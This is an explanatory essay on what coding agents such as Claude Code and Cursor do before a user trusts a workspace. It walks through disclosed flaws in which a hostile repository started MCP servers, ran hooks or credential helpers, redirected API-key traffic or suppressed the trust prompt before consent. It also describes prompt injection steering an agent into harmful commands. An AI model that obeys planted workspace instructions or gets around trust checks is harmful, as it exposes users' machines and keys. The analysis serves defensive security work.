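# What an AI Agent May Safely Do Before Anyone Has Decided to Trust Its Environment

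## What a coding agent does when it starts in a folder

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads and edits source files, runs tests and other commands, looks at the results and tries again. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer usually starts the agent from a terminal, inside the folder or repository that holds the code. That folder and its contents are the agent's workspace.

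Earlier AI programming tools only suggested text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tools into six levels of autonomy and says the security risk changes at the level where the tool begins to execute actions itself, because a flaw can then affect the developer's machine. Several makers of agents have added a trust prompt, which asks people whether they trust a workspace the first time they open it. The agent is already running when the prompt appears, and it may have read files, started other programs or contacted a server. The time between the agent's start and the person's answer is the pre-trust period, and tools differ considerably in what they do during it.

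### The model and the harness

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program has to read that text and act on it for it to affect a computer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program by its common name, the harness. The harness builds the text sent to the model, interprets the answer, carries out the edits or commands in it, and adds the results to the model's next input.

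*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the publicly available source code of Claude Code version 2.1.88. It reports that the model has no direct access to files, the shell or the network. The model can only emit a structured request, which the harness checks against its permission rules before anything happens. The paper also cites a community estimate that AI decision logic makes up about 1.6% of the code, a rough indication of how much of the agent is conventional software.

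The separation helps against prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page to make the model act against its user's wishes. A model that follows such text can request something harmful, but it can't switch off the harness's checks.

The checks sit between a request from the model and the resulting action, so they have no effect in the first seconds after start-up, when the model has requested nothing. The harness's own code reads configuration, runs other programs and opens connections at every start. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) documents two examples from projects the user had already trusted. Claude Code automatically called Git, the version-control program, and Codex started a server that the project had defined. Both happened before the user typed anything, and neither waited for a reply from the model. Training a model to resist prompt injection,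 however well it works, does not prevent these actions.

### A start, step by step

No single order holds for all agents. The least cautious one puts the trust prompt at the end:

1. The harness reads user settings, the person's own configuration, from their home directory.
2. It reads project settings, which are configuration files stored in the workspace. Teams commit such a file to give every member the same permissions and hooks (a hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a given event, such as the start of a session). In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in October 2026, the shared project file outranks the user's personal file: where both set the same option, the project's value normally applies.
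3. It queries Git to learn the current branch and which files have changed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Code collects this status once per session and attaches it to the model's standing instructions. Git also reads configuration of its own from the workspace, which later turns out to matter.
4. It loads instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which hold guidance for the model in plain text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents. All eight kept such files inside the workspace, and seven of them put the contents into the model's prompt without notifying the user.
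5. It starts MCP servers, programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. A local server is a process on the user's own machine. It runs from the moment the harness launches it, whether or not the model ever uses its tools.
6. It sends a first request to the model provider. The request carries the material gathered so far, along with the user's login or key. Many harnesses send it only after the user has typed a task, but a harness can also contact the provider earlier, for instance to check an account.
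7. It shows the trust prompt.

Real tools move the last step earlier, by varying amounts. As of August 2026, IBM's agent, Bob, asks for a decision before it loads any project-specific configuration, according to IBM's *Workspace trust*. In a folder that the user has not trusted, Gemini CLI ignores the project's environment files, does not connect to MCP servers and skips custom commands, according to Google's *Trusted Folders* (also as of August 2026). Claude Code once ran more of the sequence early than it does now. Liu and colleagues trace two disclosed flaws, both since patched, to project settings, hooks and MCP connections that took effect before the dialog.

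Claude Code now applies the rules in a project's settings file at two different times, according to Anthropic's description from the end of October 2026. Rules that forbid an action or require the agent to ask first apply immediately, because they only restrict what it can do. Rules that allow an action take effect only after someone decides to trust the folder.

The order of these checks can become circular. Claude Code also has a local settings file, meant for one person's private use in one project, and its permissions normally need no trust step. But a repository can ship a file with the same name. To tell whether the file came from the repository, Claude Code checks whether Git tracks it, yet it postpones running Git in an unfamiliar folder until the user has granted trust. Until then, in most folders, it treats the local file as if the repository had supplied it.

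### Trust prompt, action approval, sandbox

People often run these three protections together, and vendors' pages list them side by side, which doesn't help.

The trust prompt covers a whole workspace, and the user normally answers it once. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's security page for Claude Code describes a dialog that interactive sessions show in any folder the user has not yet trusted. MCP servers that the project defines have a separate approval prompt. The trust dialog does not appear in headless mode, where an agent runs with no person at the screen.

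Action approval concerns a single step the model requests, such as editing a file or running a test. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and asks the person before it edits files or runs most commands. Since version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's glossary, interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code start in auto mode by default instead. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those it judges unsafe, though the user's "ask" and "deny" rules still apply. Part of the case for this change is that people stop reading permission prompts that come too often. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of them.

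A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces this limit regardless of whether a command is a good idea. Anthropic states that approval alone does not confine a command, since a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Liu and colleagues describe authorization and isolation as separate axes, and an approved command can still run inside a sandbox.

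Only the trust prompt covers what the harness itself does at start-up. Action approval, whether by a person or a classifier, applies to what the model requests. According to Anthropic's October description, Claude Code's sandbox covers commands run through its shell tools and the processes those commands start. The description does not include hooks or MCP servers that the harness launches itself. A user can close this gap by running the entire agent in a disposable machine without sensitive credentials, as Datadog Security Labs recommend for unfamiliar repositories, but few people do that for every folder they look at. When a session starts in auto mode, the trust prompt may also be the only security question the user answers, so it matters what has already run when the prompt appears.

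### The attacker writes the workspace

In this threat model, an attacker writes the workspace and the user only opens it. The attacker can put anything in any file in the folder but controls nothing outside it. The home directory, the harness and the operating system belong to the user. One of the two adversaries that Lee and colleagues use is the same, and they note that it is familiar from the security of conventional code editors.

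*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) makes the matching distinction for agents. It classifies the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the repository as untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor can change. Joshi uses much the same boundary to derive a strict rule that nothing a folder's files declare may run or grant rights before the person trusts the folder. Joshi tested the rule only in one harness, the author's own, so it is better read as a design standard than as a description of what agents do.

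Developers often open other people's folders. Datadog Security Labs mentions take-home exercises for job interviews, open-source projects that need debugging and sample applications from vendors. It also cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone hostile projects and, when asked, say they trusted them. In the versions of Claude Code covered by Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, downloading a repository and starting the tool inside it was enough to let arbitrary code run. Anthropic had patched both flaws by 16 December 2025.

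This attacker is worth considering even though, as Lee and colleagues concede, a hostile workspace can also do damage through the code it contains, and developers often build and run a project within minutes of opening it. Many people start an agent in a folder to find out what the code does before they run it. The trust prompt offers them a choice, but answering "no" can't undo a command that has already run.

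How the folder reached the user changes what the attacker controls. Cloning a repository copies its tracked files and history, but not the sender's local Git settings or hooks. Git instead creates a new Git directory on the user's machine, the hidden folder where it keeps the repository's history and local settings. A folder handed over as files, whether in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick, can include a complete Git directory that the sender prepared. In either case, the attacker can write the project settings, instruction files and MCP server definitions. Sending the folder as files also lets the attacker write Git's local configuration.

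### An invented workspace

Suppose a stranger sends a developer a zip archive of a folder named birdcount, which holds a small program for tallying the birds seen in a garden. The archive includes the Git directory, so the sender wrote that too. The developer unpacks it, starts a coding agent inside the folder and has not yet answered any question. Everything in the folder is harmless. Its layout resembles the one Anthropic documents for Claude Code, with shared configuration in the project and personal configuration in the home directory. Other agents use similar files.

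| Part of birdcount | What it contains | What an agent might do with it before consent |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings file | A rule that lets the tests run without a question; a hook that prints the date at the start of a session | Check that the file is well formed; apply its restrictions; apply its permissions; run the hook |
| Git directory | The project's history and its local Git configuration | Notice that it exists; read the branch name directly from a file; run Git to list changed files |
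| Package manifest | The project's name and the two libraries it needs | Read it to identify the programming language; run a package manager to work out which library versions to install |
| Instruction file | A note asking for short functions and British bird names | Show it to the developer; load it into the model's context; send it to the model provider |
| MCP server definition | The name of a small local program that looks up species | Show the server's name; start the program; collect the descriptions of its tools |

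Each row runs roughly from looking at a file to acting on it, and a harness can stop at any point. Similar steps in different rows aren't always equivalent. Reading the manifest is the same operation on disk as reading the instruction file, but only the instruction file holds text meant to steer the model. Running Git to list changed files starts a program that takes its own configuration from the folder, even though the step looks read-only. Where a harness should stop in each row depends on what has gone wrong in practice and on what older software does when someone opens a file from a stranger.

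## How Visual Studio Code and Cursor open an untrusted folder

Code editors had this problem before coding agents did. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, can build a project, check its style or start its tests by following instructions in the workspace's files. Microsoft added a trust prompt in 2021 for this reason. Cursor, an AI code editor from Anysphere, is a fork of VS Code, meaning a separately developed version of Microsoft's code. Cursor has the same trust feature, but Anysphere turns it off by default. The two editors are useful to compare because they share most of their code but differ in this default.

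### One question in place of many

Before 2021, Microsoft dealt with each risk where it arose. The extension (add-on) for Jupyter notebooks had its own warning about embedded scripts. ESLint, an extension that checks JavaScript code, ran as soon as a workspace loaded, so its dialog blocked the whole editor. In *Workspace Trust*, Microsoft's explanation of the new feature, Dias (2021) called this approach a losing battle. People kept meeting slightly different questions, none of which established whether they trusted the whole folder, and each newly discovered weakness led to another question.

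Workspace Trust replaced those prompts with a single decision about whether the person trusts whoever wrote the files. Extensions can look up that decision. Dias reasoned that an editor can't tell whether code is malicious, but the person usually knows whether it came from their employer, a friend or a stranger. Microsoft introduced the feature in Visual Studio Code's *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021) and linked it to CVE-2021-34529, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Dias, nobody had yet carried out an attack through VS Code, because outside experts had reported the weaknesses first.

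### What restricted mode holds back

According to Microsoft's documentation as of December 2026, VS Code opens a new folder in restricted mode, with a banner across the top. The user can read and edit the files, and can grant trust from the banner at any time. VS Code also asks for trust if the user tries something that needs it, such as starting a debugger. If they cancel, the folder stays restricted.

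| Feature | In an untrusted folder | Microsoft's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | They do not run | Any file could enter the model's context and carry a prompt injection |
| Terminal | It does not open until the person grants trust | Shells can run code automatically because of what a folder contains |
| Tasks (commands that a project defines) | VS Code asks for trust before it runs or even lists them | Everyone who clones the repository receives its tasks, including malicious ones |
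| Debugging | VS Code asks for trust before a session starts | Debugging extensions start other programs |
| Project settings | VS Code ignores some of them | Some settings choose which program to run |
| Extensions | Most stay off unless their authors have declared support | Most extensions run code, and a project's settings can misdirect them |

The 2021 list had only the last four rows. The terminal restriction also affects coding agents from other companies, because developers start many of them from a terminal. By default, a person has to trust the folder before starting such an agent in VS Code's terminal.

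VS Code uses gating for tasks, holding them back until the person grants trust. For some extensions it uses stripping, running them early but without the dangerous settings. Extension authors choose which technique applies. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide*, they can declare full, limited, or no support for restricted mode. An extension with no support stays off until the person grants trust. An author who declares limited support has to switch off the risky functions, and can also list settings for which VS Code ignores the project's value and uses only the user's own. For example, the built-in PHP extension can call a separate program to check PHP files, but a project can't choose that program until the person trusts the folder.

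If an extension doesn't declare whether it supports restricted mode, VS Code assumes that it doesn't and disables it in that mode. An unmaintained extension therefore inconveniences the user somewhat but doesn't expose them to the folder. Colour themes and other extensions without code of their own are exempt.

The guide also tells developers to ask whether their extension relies on files in the workspace, whether it treats any of them as code, and whether a project's settings can affect what it executes. A setting that ends up as part of a command needs trust, but the same setting may not if the extension reads it only to decide which help text to show. Microsoft's test therefore depends on what a program does with a value after reading it, and much of what an agent reads at start-up could be sorted in the same way.

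Restricted mode has gaps, some of them deliberate. VS Code trusts an empty window by default, and it automatically trusts some managed environments, such as GitHub's hosted Codespaces. Microsoft warns that a malicious extension can run its own code and ignore restricted mode. Digital Matters' *One Link Can Bypass VS Code Workspace Trust* (2026) reports that the security firm Remedio found that a single click in a restricted folder could install an extension. Microsoft rated the issue as moderate. According to paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026), VS Code separately fixed a Git problem in 2021 that later turned up in coding agents.

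### The complaints, and two answers to them

In 2021 the trust prompt was a large dialog that appeared for every new folder, before users could see what was inside. People complained on Twitter, Reddit and Microsoft's issue tracker, and some felt that an editor shouldn't ask whether they trusted a folder. Dias answered that VS Code, like most modern editors, runs code from the workspace on the user's behalf, and that an attack might not even require the user to open a source file.

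Microsoft first tested versions that opened folders in restricted mode, marked them with small icons and asked for trust only when a feature needed it. People overlooked the icons and ignored the notification. In user studies, participants thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. Microsoft then decided to interrupt people at the start with a dialog. *VS Code Update Improves Workspace Trust, Jupyter Functionality* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021) reports that Microsoft defended the dialog as a way to let users decide early and understand the consequences.

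To make the dialog appear less often, Microsoft let people trust a parent folder, which covers every folder below it. Dias kept code from Microsoft's own repositories in one trusted folder and put everything else in a "scratch" folder, where each project needed its own decision. This arrangement works only as long as people remember which folder is which, because if someone clones a stranger's repository into the trusted folder, Visual Studio Code trusts it without showing the dialog.

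On 24 June 2026 Microsoft returned to a version of the quieter design. With release 1.126, Visual Studio Code (2026) stopped showing the dialog by default, so that people can look through a new folder before deciding whether to trust it. Dias had already chosen this setting personally in 2021. The release also removed a "Trust Parent" button from the page where people manage trust. It looked much like the "Trust" button next to it, and Microsoft thought it too easy to press by mistake. People can still trust a parent folder, now by adding its path to a list.

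The new default resembles the one that failed in testing, although a banner is harder to miss than an icon. Some people will probably still wonder why much of the editor doesn't work. But this does little harm to security, because anyone who overlooks the banner stays in restricted mode. With a dialog, people may well press "yes" just to get rid of it. The new default also lets people read the files before answering, which the 2021 dialog prevented when it would have been most useful.

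### Cursor leaves the feature off

A project can mark one of its tasks to start when someone opens the folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) reported that in Cursor, with Workspace Trust off, such a task ran as soon as a developer opened the folder, with the developer's own access to files, keys and online accounts. If the sender of birdcount had included such a task, VS Code would have held it back until the developer trusted the folder, and Cursor would have run it without a prompt.

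Anysphere had known about this since at least November 2023. *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, by the security company Imperva, traces the issue to a GitHub report from that month, in which a maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could turn it on. Imperva added an example in which viewing a PHP file in Cursor could be enough to run a program that came with the folder. The program was run through a project setting of the kind that VS Code's PHP extension ignores in restricted mode. Imperva contacted Cursor about the default but had received no reply by the time it published.

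Anysphere told Oasis that Workspace Trust is off by default because it disables AI and other features of Cursor, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). The company promised updated security guidance that would set out its position and explain how users and organisations could enable Workspace Trust, but it did not mention changing the default.

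A year later, in September 2026, Cursor still left Workspace Trust off by default. Its stated reason, on its *Agent Security* page, was that restricted mode breaks AI features. The page explained how to turn Workspace Trust on and noted that organisations can enforce it on their employees' machines. For untrusted repositories, Cursor recommended using a basic text editor instead.

Anysphere is right that restricted mode disables AI features, and Microsoft accepts this in VS Code, where agents don't run in a restricted folder. The loss matters more for Cursor, since many people use it for those features and would have little reason to open it without them. This is an argument against restricted mode as a whole, but it doesn't explain why a stranger's task has to start automatically. Oasis also recommended a narrower setting that stops automatic tasks, and Help Net Security presents it as the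 alternative for people who can't give up the AI features. Anysphere could have made that setting the default, but the *Agent Security* page doesn't discuss this option.

Cursor's default seems even stranger given the rules for its own agent. The agent may edit most files in the workspace without asking, but it needs approval to change configuration files such as the workspace's settings. Cursor's October 2025 guidance had the same rule. Anysphere evidently considers changes to those files dangerous when its own agent makes them, yet by default Cursor applies the files without approval when they come with a stranger's repository. MCP is an exception, because Cursor requires approval for every connection to an MCP server, whether or not Workspace Trust is on.

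The advice to use a text editor helps people who are already suspicious of a folder, but it is less useful to those who open an unfamiliar project in Cursor because they want the AI to explain it. VS Code doesn't help them either, since they would have to trust the folder before asking an agent what is in it. Neither editor opens a stranger's folder by default in a mode where the AI can read the files but nothing in the folder can start a program.

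The editor Zed (2025) has since moved in Microsoft's direction. In December 2025 it announced a trust mechanism for project settings, MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor). Its developers called the mechanism their first step towards secure defaults.

### Commands that ran before Cursor's own trust prompt

Anysphere also makes a command-line agent that does ask users whether they trust a workspace. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security found that a repository could run commands before the user had trusted it (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*).

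The flaw was in an optional feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's own files by having it work in a separate copy of the repository, a Git worktree. The new copy has no built files, so the agent ran a set-up step by default. It took the commands from a file in the repository and ran them before showing the trust prompt. They ran outside the sandbox, even if the developer had switched it on. Unlike a hostile Git configuration, the file arrived with an ordinary clone.

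Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July. On 23 July Cursor released a build that ran the set-up commands only after the user answered the trust prompt. On 29 July the company closed the report as "informative", a category for reports without security impact, and it published no advisory. Manifold published its findings on 10 August and said the sandbox problem was still present in current builds.

Cursor's reasons for the closure are public only through Manifold's account. In that account, Cursor said that an attack requires the user to clone or open a repository the attacker controls, and that Manifold had not demonstrated a bypass of workspace trust. Mascellino asked Cursor about the closure and the missing advisory but had no response by publication.

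Applied generally, the first reason would rule out every flaw in which the attacker writes the workspace. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what people use the product for. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier Cursor flaw with the same precondition, in which a file from the repository started a server when someone opened the folder. That flaw was rated 8.8 ("high") for severity, and Cursor patched it five months before the worktree feature came out.

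The second reason holds only in the narrow sense that nobody had to bypass the trust prompt, because the commands ran before it appeared. Cursor's fix was to show the prompt first, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the order had no bearing on security. However, a company can tidy up a feature without conceding that it was vulnerable, and the developer did have to select the worktree option. The missing advisory also matters in practice because, as Manifold noted, advisories reach people who are still running older builds, and Cursor's July changelog did not list the new build.

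Some Cursor users want fewer prompts. In the forum post *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, one reported as a bug that they now had to approve set-up steps that used to run automatically. A reply in a related thread, *New /worktree waits for approval due to sandbox*, attributed the approvals for creating a worktree to the sandbox and said the team was working to remove them. Another user, in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent*, asked for a way to skip the command-line agent's trust prompt because they worked in many folders. The suggested workaround, which satisfied the user, was to trust a parent folder once, the same broad grant of trust that Microsoft had made harder to give by accident. The agent would then not ask about any repository inside that folder, including ones created later.

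### Attacks on people who said yes

The two editors show how much a default setting matters. Cursor inherited the code that would have stopped Oasis's task, but Anysphere shipped it turned off. Any user could have turned it on, but people who had never heard of the setting got no protection from it, and they were also the least likely to take other precautions. Anysphere chose convenience over protection, and most users had no reason to notice the choice.

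Oasis and Imperva demonstrated the problem with their own examples and did not identify any victims among Cursor users. The documented attacks of this kind used VS Code, which has the safer default. In January 2026 Jamf Threat Labs described attackers who hid commands in task files. The commands ran after victims cloned and opened a repository. In the fake-recruiter campaign that Datadog Security Labs cites, VS Code ran a project's task once the developers had granted trust.

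Jamf's findings set off an argument on the forum Hacker News about who was at fault. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026), a member of the VS Code team replied that Workspace Trust exists to prevent such attacks, and that people who click through the warning give up its protection. The team member also argued that blocking automatic tasks would not have been enough, because the editor and its extensions run code from a trusted folder in many other ways. This describes the software accurately but is less convincing as a defence of the dialog, because people had to answer it before they could look at the files, and attackers sometimes told them which answer to give.

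These cases don't show that Workspace Trust fails, because attacks that it stopped leave no victims to report. Comparing the number of compromised users in each editor wouldn't settle the question either, since those numbers would mostly reflect how many people use each editor and whom the attackers chose to target. Microsoft's June 2026 change is a better test, because the same editor went from asking immediately to waiting. If people now trust fewer of the folders they open, or trust them only after reading some of the files, then people were answering the old dialog without really making a decision. The release notes include no figures on either point.

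## Project settings that Claude Code applied before the trust prompt

Cursor's command-line agent took its early commands from a single file, for one optional feature. Claude Code's project settings file affects much more of the program, and Claude Code used to act on parts of it before the user answered the trust prompt. By March 2026, Anthropic had fixed four such problems.

### Why teams keep agent settings in the repository

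A team can keep a settings file in its repository so that members don't each have to configure the agent by hand. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, mentions hooks that reformat code after every edit and hooks that block changes to production files. In late 2026, Anthropic's example of a team's settings file included a hook that runs a script from the repository, rules about pushing code and reading a file of secrets, and limits for the sandbox. Many of these settings make the agent safer, so a team has good reason to want them on everyone's machine.

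A stranger's repository can contain the same kind of file, and programs normally read their configuration before doing anything else, including showing a prompt. If the tool treats the project's file as configuration at that point, the stranger has configured the tool before it asks the user whether to trust them. Careful personal settings may not help, because project settings normally override them.

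Donenfeld and Vanunu also point out that developers tend to regard configuration files as metadata and review them less carefully than code. A hostile change can therefore arrive in a pull request (a proposed change) to a project that the developer already uses. The trust prompt is little help in that case, because the developer answered it long ago. It should help when someone opens an unfamiliar folder for the first time, but these four flaws weakened it in that situation.

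### MCP servers that started before the answer

Check Point's first report to Anthropic, in July 2025, was about hooks that ran after the user accepted a prompt that didn't mention them. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to warn that commands from the project's MCP configuration might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu expected this to make users harder to fool, so they looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent.

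They found one in a pair of settings that approve MCP servers in advance. One setting approves every server the project defines, and the other approves servers by name. A team can use them to give new members its database or GitHub tools without a manual step. Both settings worked from the project's own settings file, so whoever wrote the workspace could both define a server and approve it. If the sender of birdcount had used them, the program that looks up species would have arrived already approved.

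When the researchers started Claude Code in a folder set up this way, their harmless test program opened on top of the unanswered trust prompt. The prompt's improved wording made no difference because nobody had had time to read it.

Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. An MCP server now can't start before the user approves it, even if the project's settings contain an approval. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version and includes a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

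Anthropic's advisory, which appears in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributed the flaw to a bug in the trust dialog's implementation. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because a dialog can block a server only if the rest of the program refuses approvals from other sources, and this program accepted one from the project's file.

### Requests that carried the user's API key

An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's account, and anyone who has it can use the account. Claude Code sends the key with its requests to the model provider. The destination address is configurable so that an organisation can, for example, route requests through its own gateway. Before the fix, the project's settings file could change this address, and Claude Code used the new one immediately.

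The address is stored in an environment variable, a named value that a program usually inherits from the shell that started it. Settings files can also define these variables. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, a value in a settings file normally replaces the one from the shell, so users usually can't protect a variable by setting it correctly in the shell.

Donenfeld and Vanunu first changed the address for their own research, so that Claude Code's traffic would pass through a proxy, a program that relays requests and let them read each one. Claude Code sent several requests before the researchers could answer the trust prompt. These requests appeared to contain prompts that prepare the session, along with the names of files in the repository and recent commit messages (notes developers attach to their changes). Every request also included the researchers' full API key.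 If a hostile project had set the address, Claude Code would have sent the key to the attacker's server before the user answered the prompt.

This attack ran no code from the workspace. Claude Code made requests that it would have made anyway, and the project's settings only determined where they went. A harness that never runs a project's programs before the user trusts the project could still have this flaw.

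The early requests were a problem even when they went to the correct address, Anthropic's. The user had presumably chosen Anthropic as a provider but had not yet agreed to use it in this folder. That hardly matters with a stranger's repository, since the stranger already knows the file names. It matters more in a client's confidential folder, where someone might answer "no" because they don't want anything to leave the machine.

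According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic fixed the problem by deferring all network activity until after the person answered the trust prompt. A narrower fix would have ignored only the project's address until the person granted trust. Deferring all traffic protects the key, keeps file names and commit messages on the machine, and covers any other setting that might redirect early traffic, including undiscovered ones. It probably causes a short delay the first time someone opens a folder, because Claude Code can't contact the server while it waits for the answer.

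The record at MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-21852 and gives 2.0.65 as the fixed version. Check Point's timeline dates the fix to 28 December 2025, but Sonar describes a later version, 2.0.71, as already patched by 16 December, so the version number is a safer guide than the date. The MITRE record also includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 21 January 2026, which lists no exploitation. Anthropic published its advisory that same day, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) shows, and Check Point did not publish its full report until 25 February. The assessment therefore can't rule out later attacks on people who were still running an old version.

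### Commands from a credential helper and a hook

Researchers at Sonar found that Claude Code ran Git commands that could run code from the folder before the trust prompt appeared. It also applied two kinds of project setting that ran commands chosen by the project's author before the prompt.

One such setting was the credential helper, a script that produces the key for requests to the model. The example in Anthropic's October 2025 documentation generates a temporary key, which is safer than keeping a permanent one in a file. Claude Code ran the helper at start-up. This makes sense when the user or an employer wrote the script, since the agent can't contact the model without a key. But the project's settings file could also name a helper, and Claude Code would run it even if a stranger had written it.

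The other setting was hooks. Sonar reports that a project could define a hook that ran before the trust prompt. Check Point's first report was also about hooks, but there the person had already accepted the prompt, so Anthropic could respond by explaining more clearly what accepting it meant. A clearer explanation wouldn't help with the hook Sonar describes, because its command ran before the person saw the prompt.

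Anthropic fixed the handling of both settings in version 2.0.71 by moving the functions that run commands or load potentially dangerous settings so that they run only after the user confirms trust. Sonar recommends the same order to makers of other tools.

The dates reflect poorly on how Anthropic had been fixing these problems. In September 2025 it stopped MCP servers from starting before the trust prompt, but other settings from the same project could still start programs until version 2.0.71. In November it published an advisory about code that the package manager Yarn could run before the prompt, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reproduces. Each fix was reasonable for the reported flaw, but none of the earlier ones stopped Claude Code from applying any of the project settings file until after the prompt.

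### A setting that suppressed the trust prompt

Claude Code's permission mode determines how much the agent may do without asking. The most permissive mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines. People can choose a default mode in a settings file so they don't have to select it for each session.

Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 determined the permission mode before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. They read the mode from settings that included the project's own file, according to the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026). A repository could therefore select the most permissive mode, and Claude Code would skip the trust prompt when the user first opened the folder.

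It may be reasonable to skip questions for a user who has asked to skip them, but Claude Code mistakenly treated the project author's choice as the user's. NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cyber security centre, classifies the flaw as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision".

An attacker could exploit this without making the workspace run anything at start-up. The session began in a mode where the agent carries out the model's requests without approval, so a prompt injection in a source file could lead to the agent running a harmful command. The user saw neither the trust prompt nor the later permission prompts, and might not have noticed they were missing. With the other three flaws, the trust prompt still appeared.

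Mondoo, a security company, gives this flaw a severity score of 7.7, lower than the 8.7 for the early MCP servers. The assumed damage to the user's machine is the same in both, but this score is lower because it includes the assumption that an attack depends on some further condition. In the MITRE record, CISA again lists no exploitation but rates the technical impact as total, compared with partial for the API key flaw.

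Version 2.1.53 stopped the project's choice of mode from suppressing the trust prompt. According to Anthropic, any settings file could still turn on the most permissive mode until version 2.1.257. Since then, Claude Code has ignored that mode when the shared or local project settings select it, even in a trusted folder. Anthropic evidently concluded that even a trusted repository should not be able to select this mode.

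### Reading a setting, applying it, and letting it decide about consent

A harness can read a settings file without applying it. Claude Code's trust prompt now lists the permissions and extra directories that a folder would grant, which requires reading the project's file. When a user moves an existing session into an untrusted folder, the prompt also lists the hooks and helper commands that the folder would activate. These lists give people specific information to base their answer on. Reading the file carries some risk, since the code that reads it could have a bug, but none of the four flaws depended on such a bug.

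A program applies a setting when the setting changes how the program behaves. Claude Code did this when it ran the project's credential helper or sent requests to the project's address before the user had answered the trust prompt. Those settings would have been legitimate in a trusted folder, and a person who trusts the folder may well want them, so waiting for the answer solves the problem.

A setting can also affect whether the user is asked for a decision. The MCP approvals took the place of the user's answer, and the permission mode removed the trust prompt. For settings like these, the harness needs rules about who may set them, as well as when they may take effect. Anthropic's settings reference from late 2026 has several rules about who may set them. An untrusted repository can't skip the warning that appears before a session enters the most permissive mode. A repository also can't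 turn on a setting that makes Claude Code refuse actions instead of asking about them. That setting only makes the agent more restrictive, but it still takes a decision away from the user.

It isn't always obvious whether a setting restricts the agent. Claude Code has a setting that turns hooks off, and putting it in an ordinary settings file also turns off the user's own hooks. Fewer commands then run automatically, but this can remove a protection, because some people write hooks to block dangerous edits. Whoever classifies the setting has to consider what the hooks were doing.

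### One setting at a time, or none until trust

Anthropic decides the treatment of each setting separately. In late 2026 its documentation described three kinds of treatment for the project's shared file:

| When Claude Code applies it | Examples | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Rules that forbid an action or require a question | They can only limit the agent |
| After the person trusts the folder | Rules that allow an action; access to more directories; sources of plugins; most environment variables | They give the agent or the project new abilities, but a team may need them |
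| Never | The most permissive mode; auto mode; most settings for exporting usage data; changes to what the user's keys do | The choice belongs to the user or the employer |

This approach keeps a team's protections in force in every session, including headless ones. If the harness ignored all project settings until someone granted trust, a shared rule that forbids the agent to read a file of secrets would not apply in an automated build, where nobody is present to do so. Sorting the settings also lets Anthropic treat related ones differently. For example, a repository may turn off some kinds of usage reporting but may not choose where the reports go.

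The disadvantage is that there are so many settings to sort. Anthropic's reference has more than a hundred entries, and a setting's name doesn't always reveal the danger. A custom status line, the row of text below the input box, runs a command to produce that text, and another setting runs a command to suggest file names as the user types. Anthropic also has to consider small deceptions. It ignores a project's labels for the model menu so that a cloned repository can't rename the choices. Someone has to judge every new setting and reconsider an old one when it gains a new function. Anthropic was still changing the rules well after the four fixes. Since version 2.1.285, for example, a project can no longer override a user's refusal to let commands run outside the sandbox.

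Ignoring all project settings until the user trusts the project requires far fewer judgements. A new setting is ignored by default, even if its developer never thought about security. IBM's Bob works this way. The rule would have stopped the MCP servers, the redirected requests, the credential helper, the hook and the suppressed prompt without anyone knowing about those flaws in advance. It would not have stopped Claude Code from sending file names to Anthropic before the user answered the trust prompt, because that happened without any project setting. Anthropic needed the separate rule about network activity to prevent that.

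Claude Code already has an option for headless runs that comes close to ignoring the project's configuration. A user can tell it to read only their personal settings, and it then skips the project's settings files and MCP definitions. Anthropic also documents a leaner start-up mode that skips the project's hooks and MCP servers but still applies the project's environment variables and some of its credential helpers. Someone who chose that mode for safety would need to know about those exceptions, whereas a rule of reading no project configuration is easy to understand.

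Since version 2.0.65, Claude Code doesn't contact the model in an interactive session until the user has answered the trust prompt, so the model can't request anything before then for a project's rules to forbid. Loading those restrictions immediately after the user accepts would protect the user just as well as loading them earlier. Early loading is mainly useful in headless runs, where a harness could apply the restrictions without applying any other project settings.

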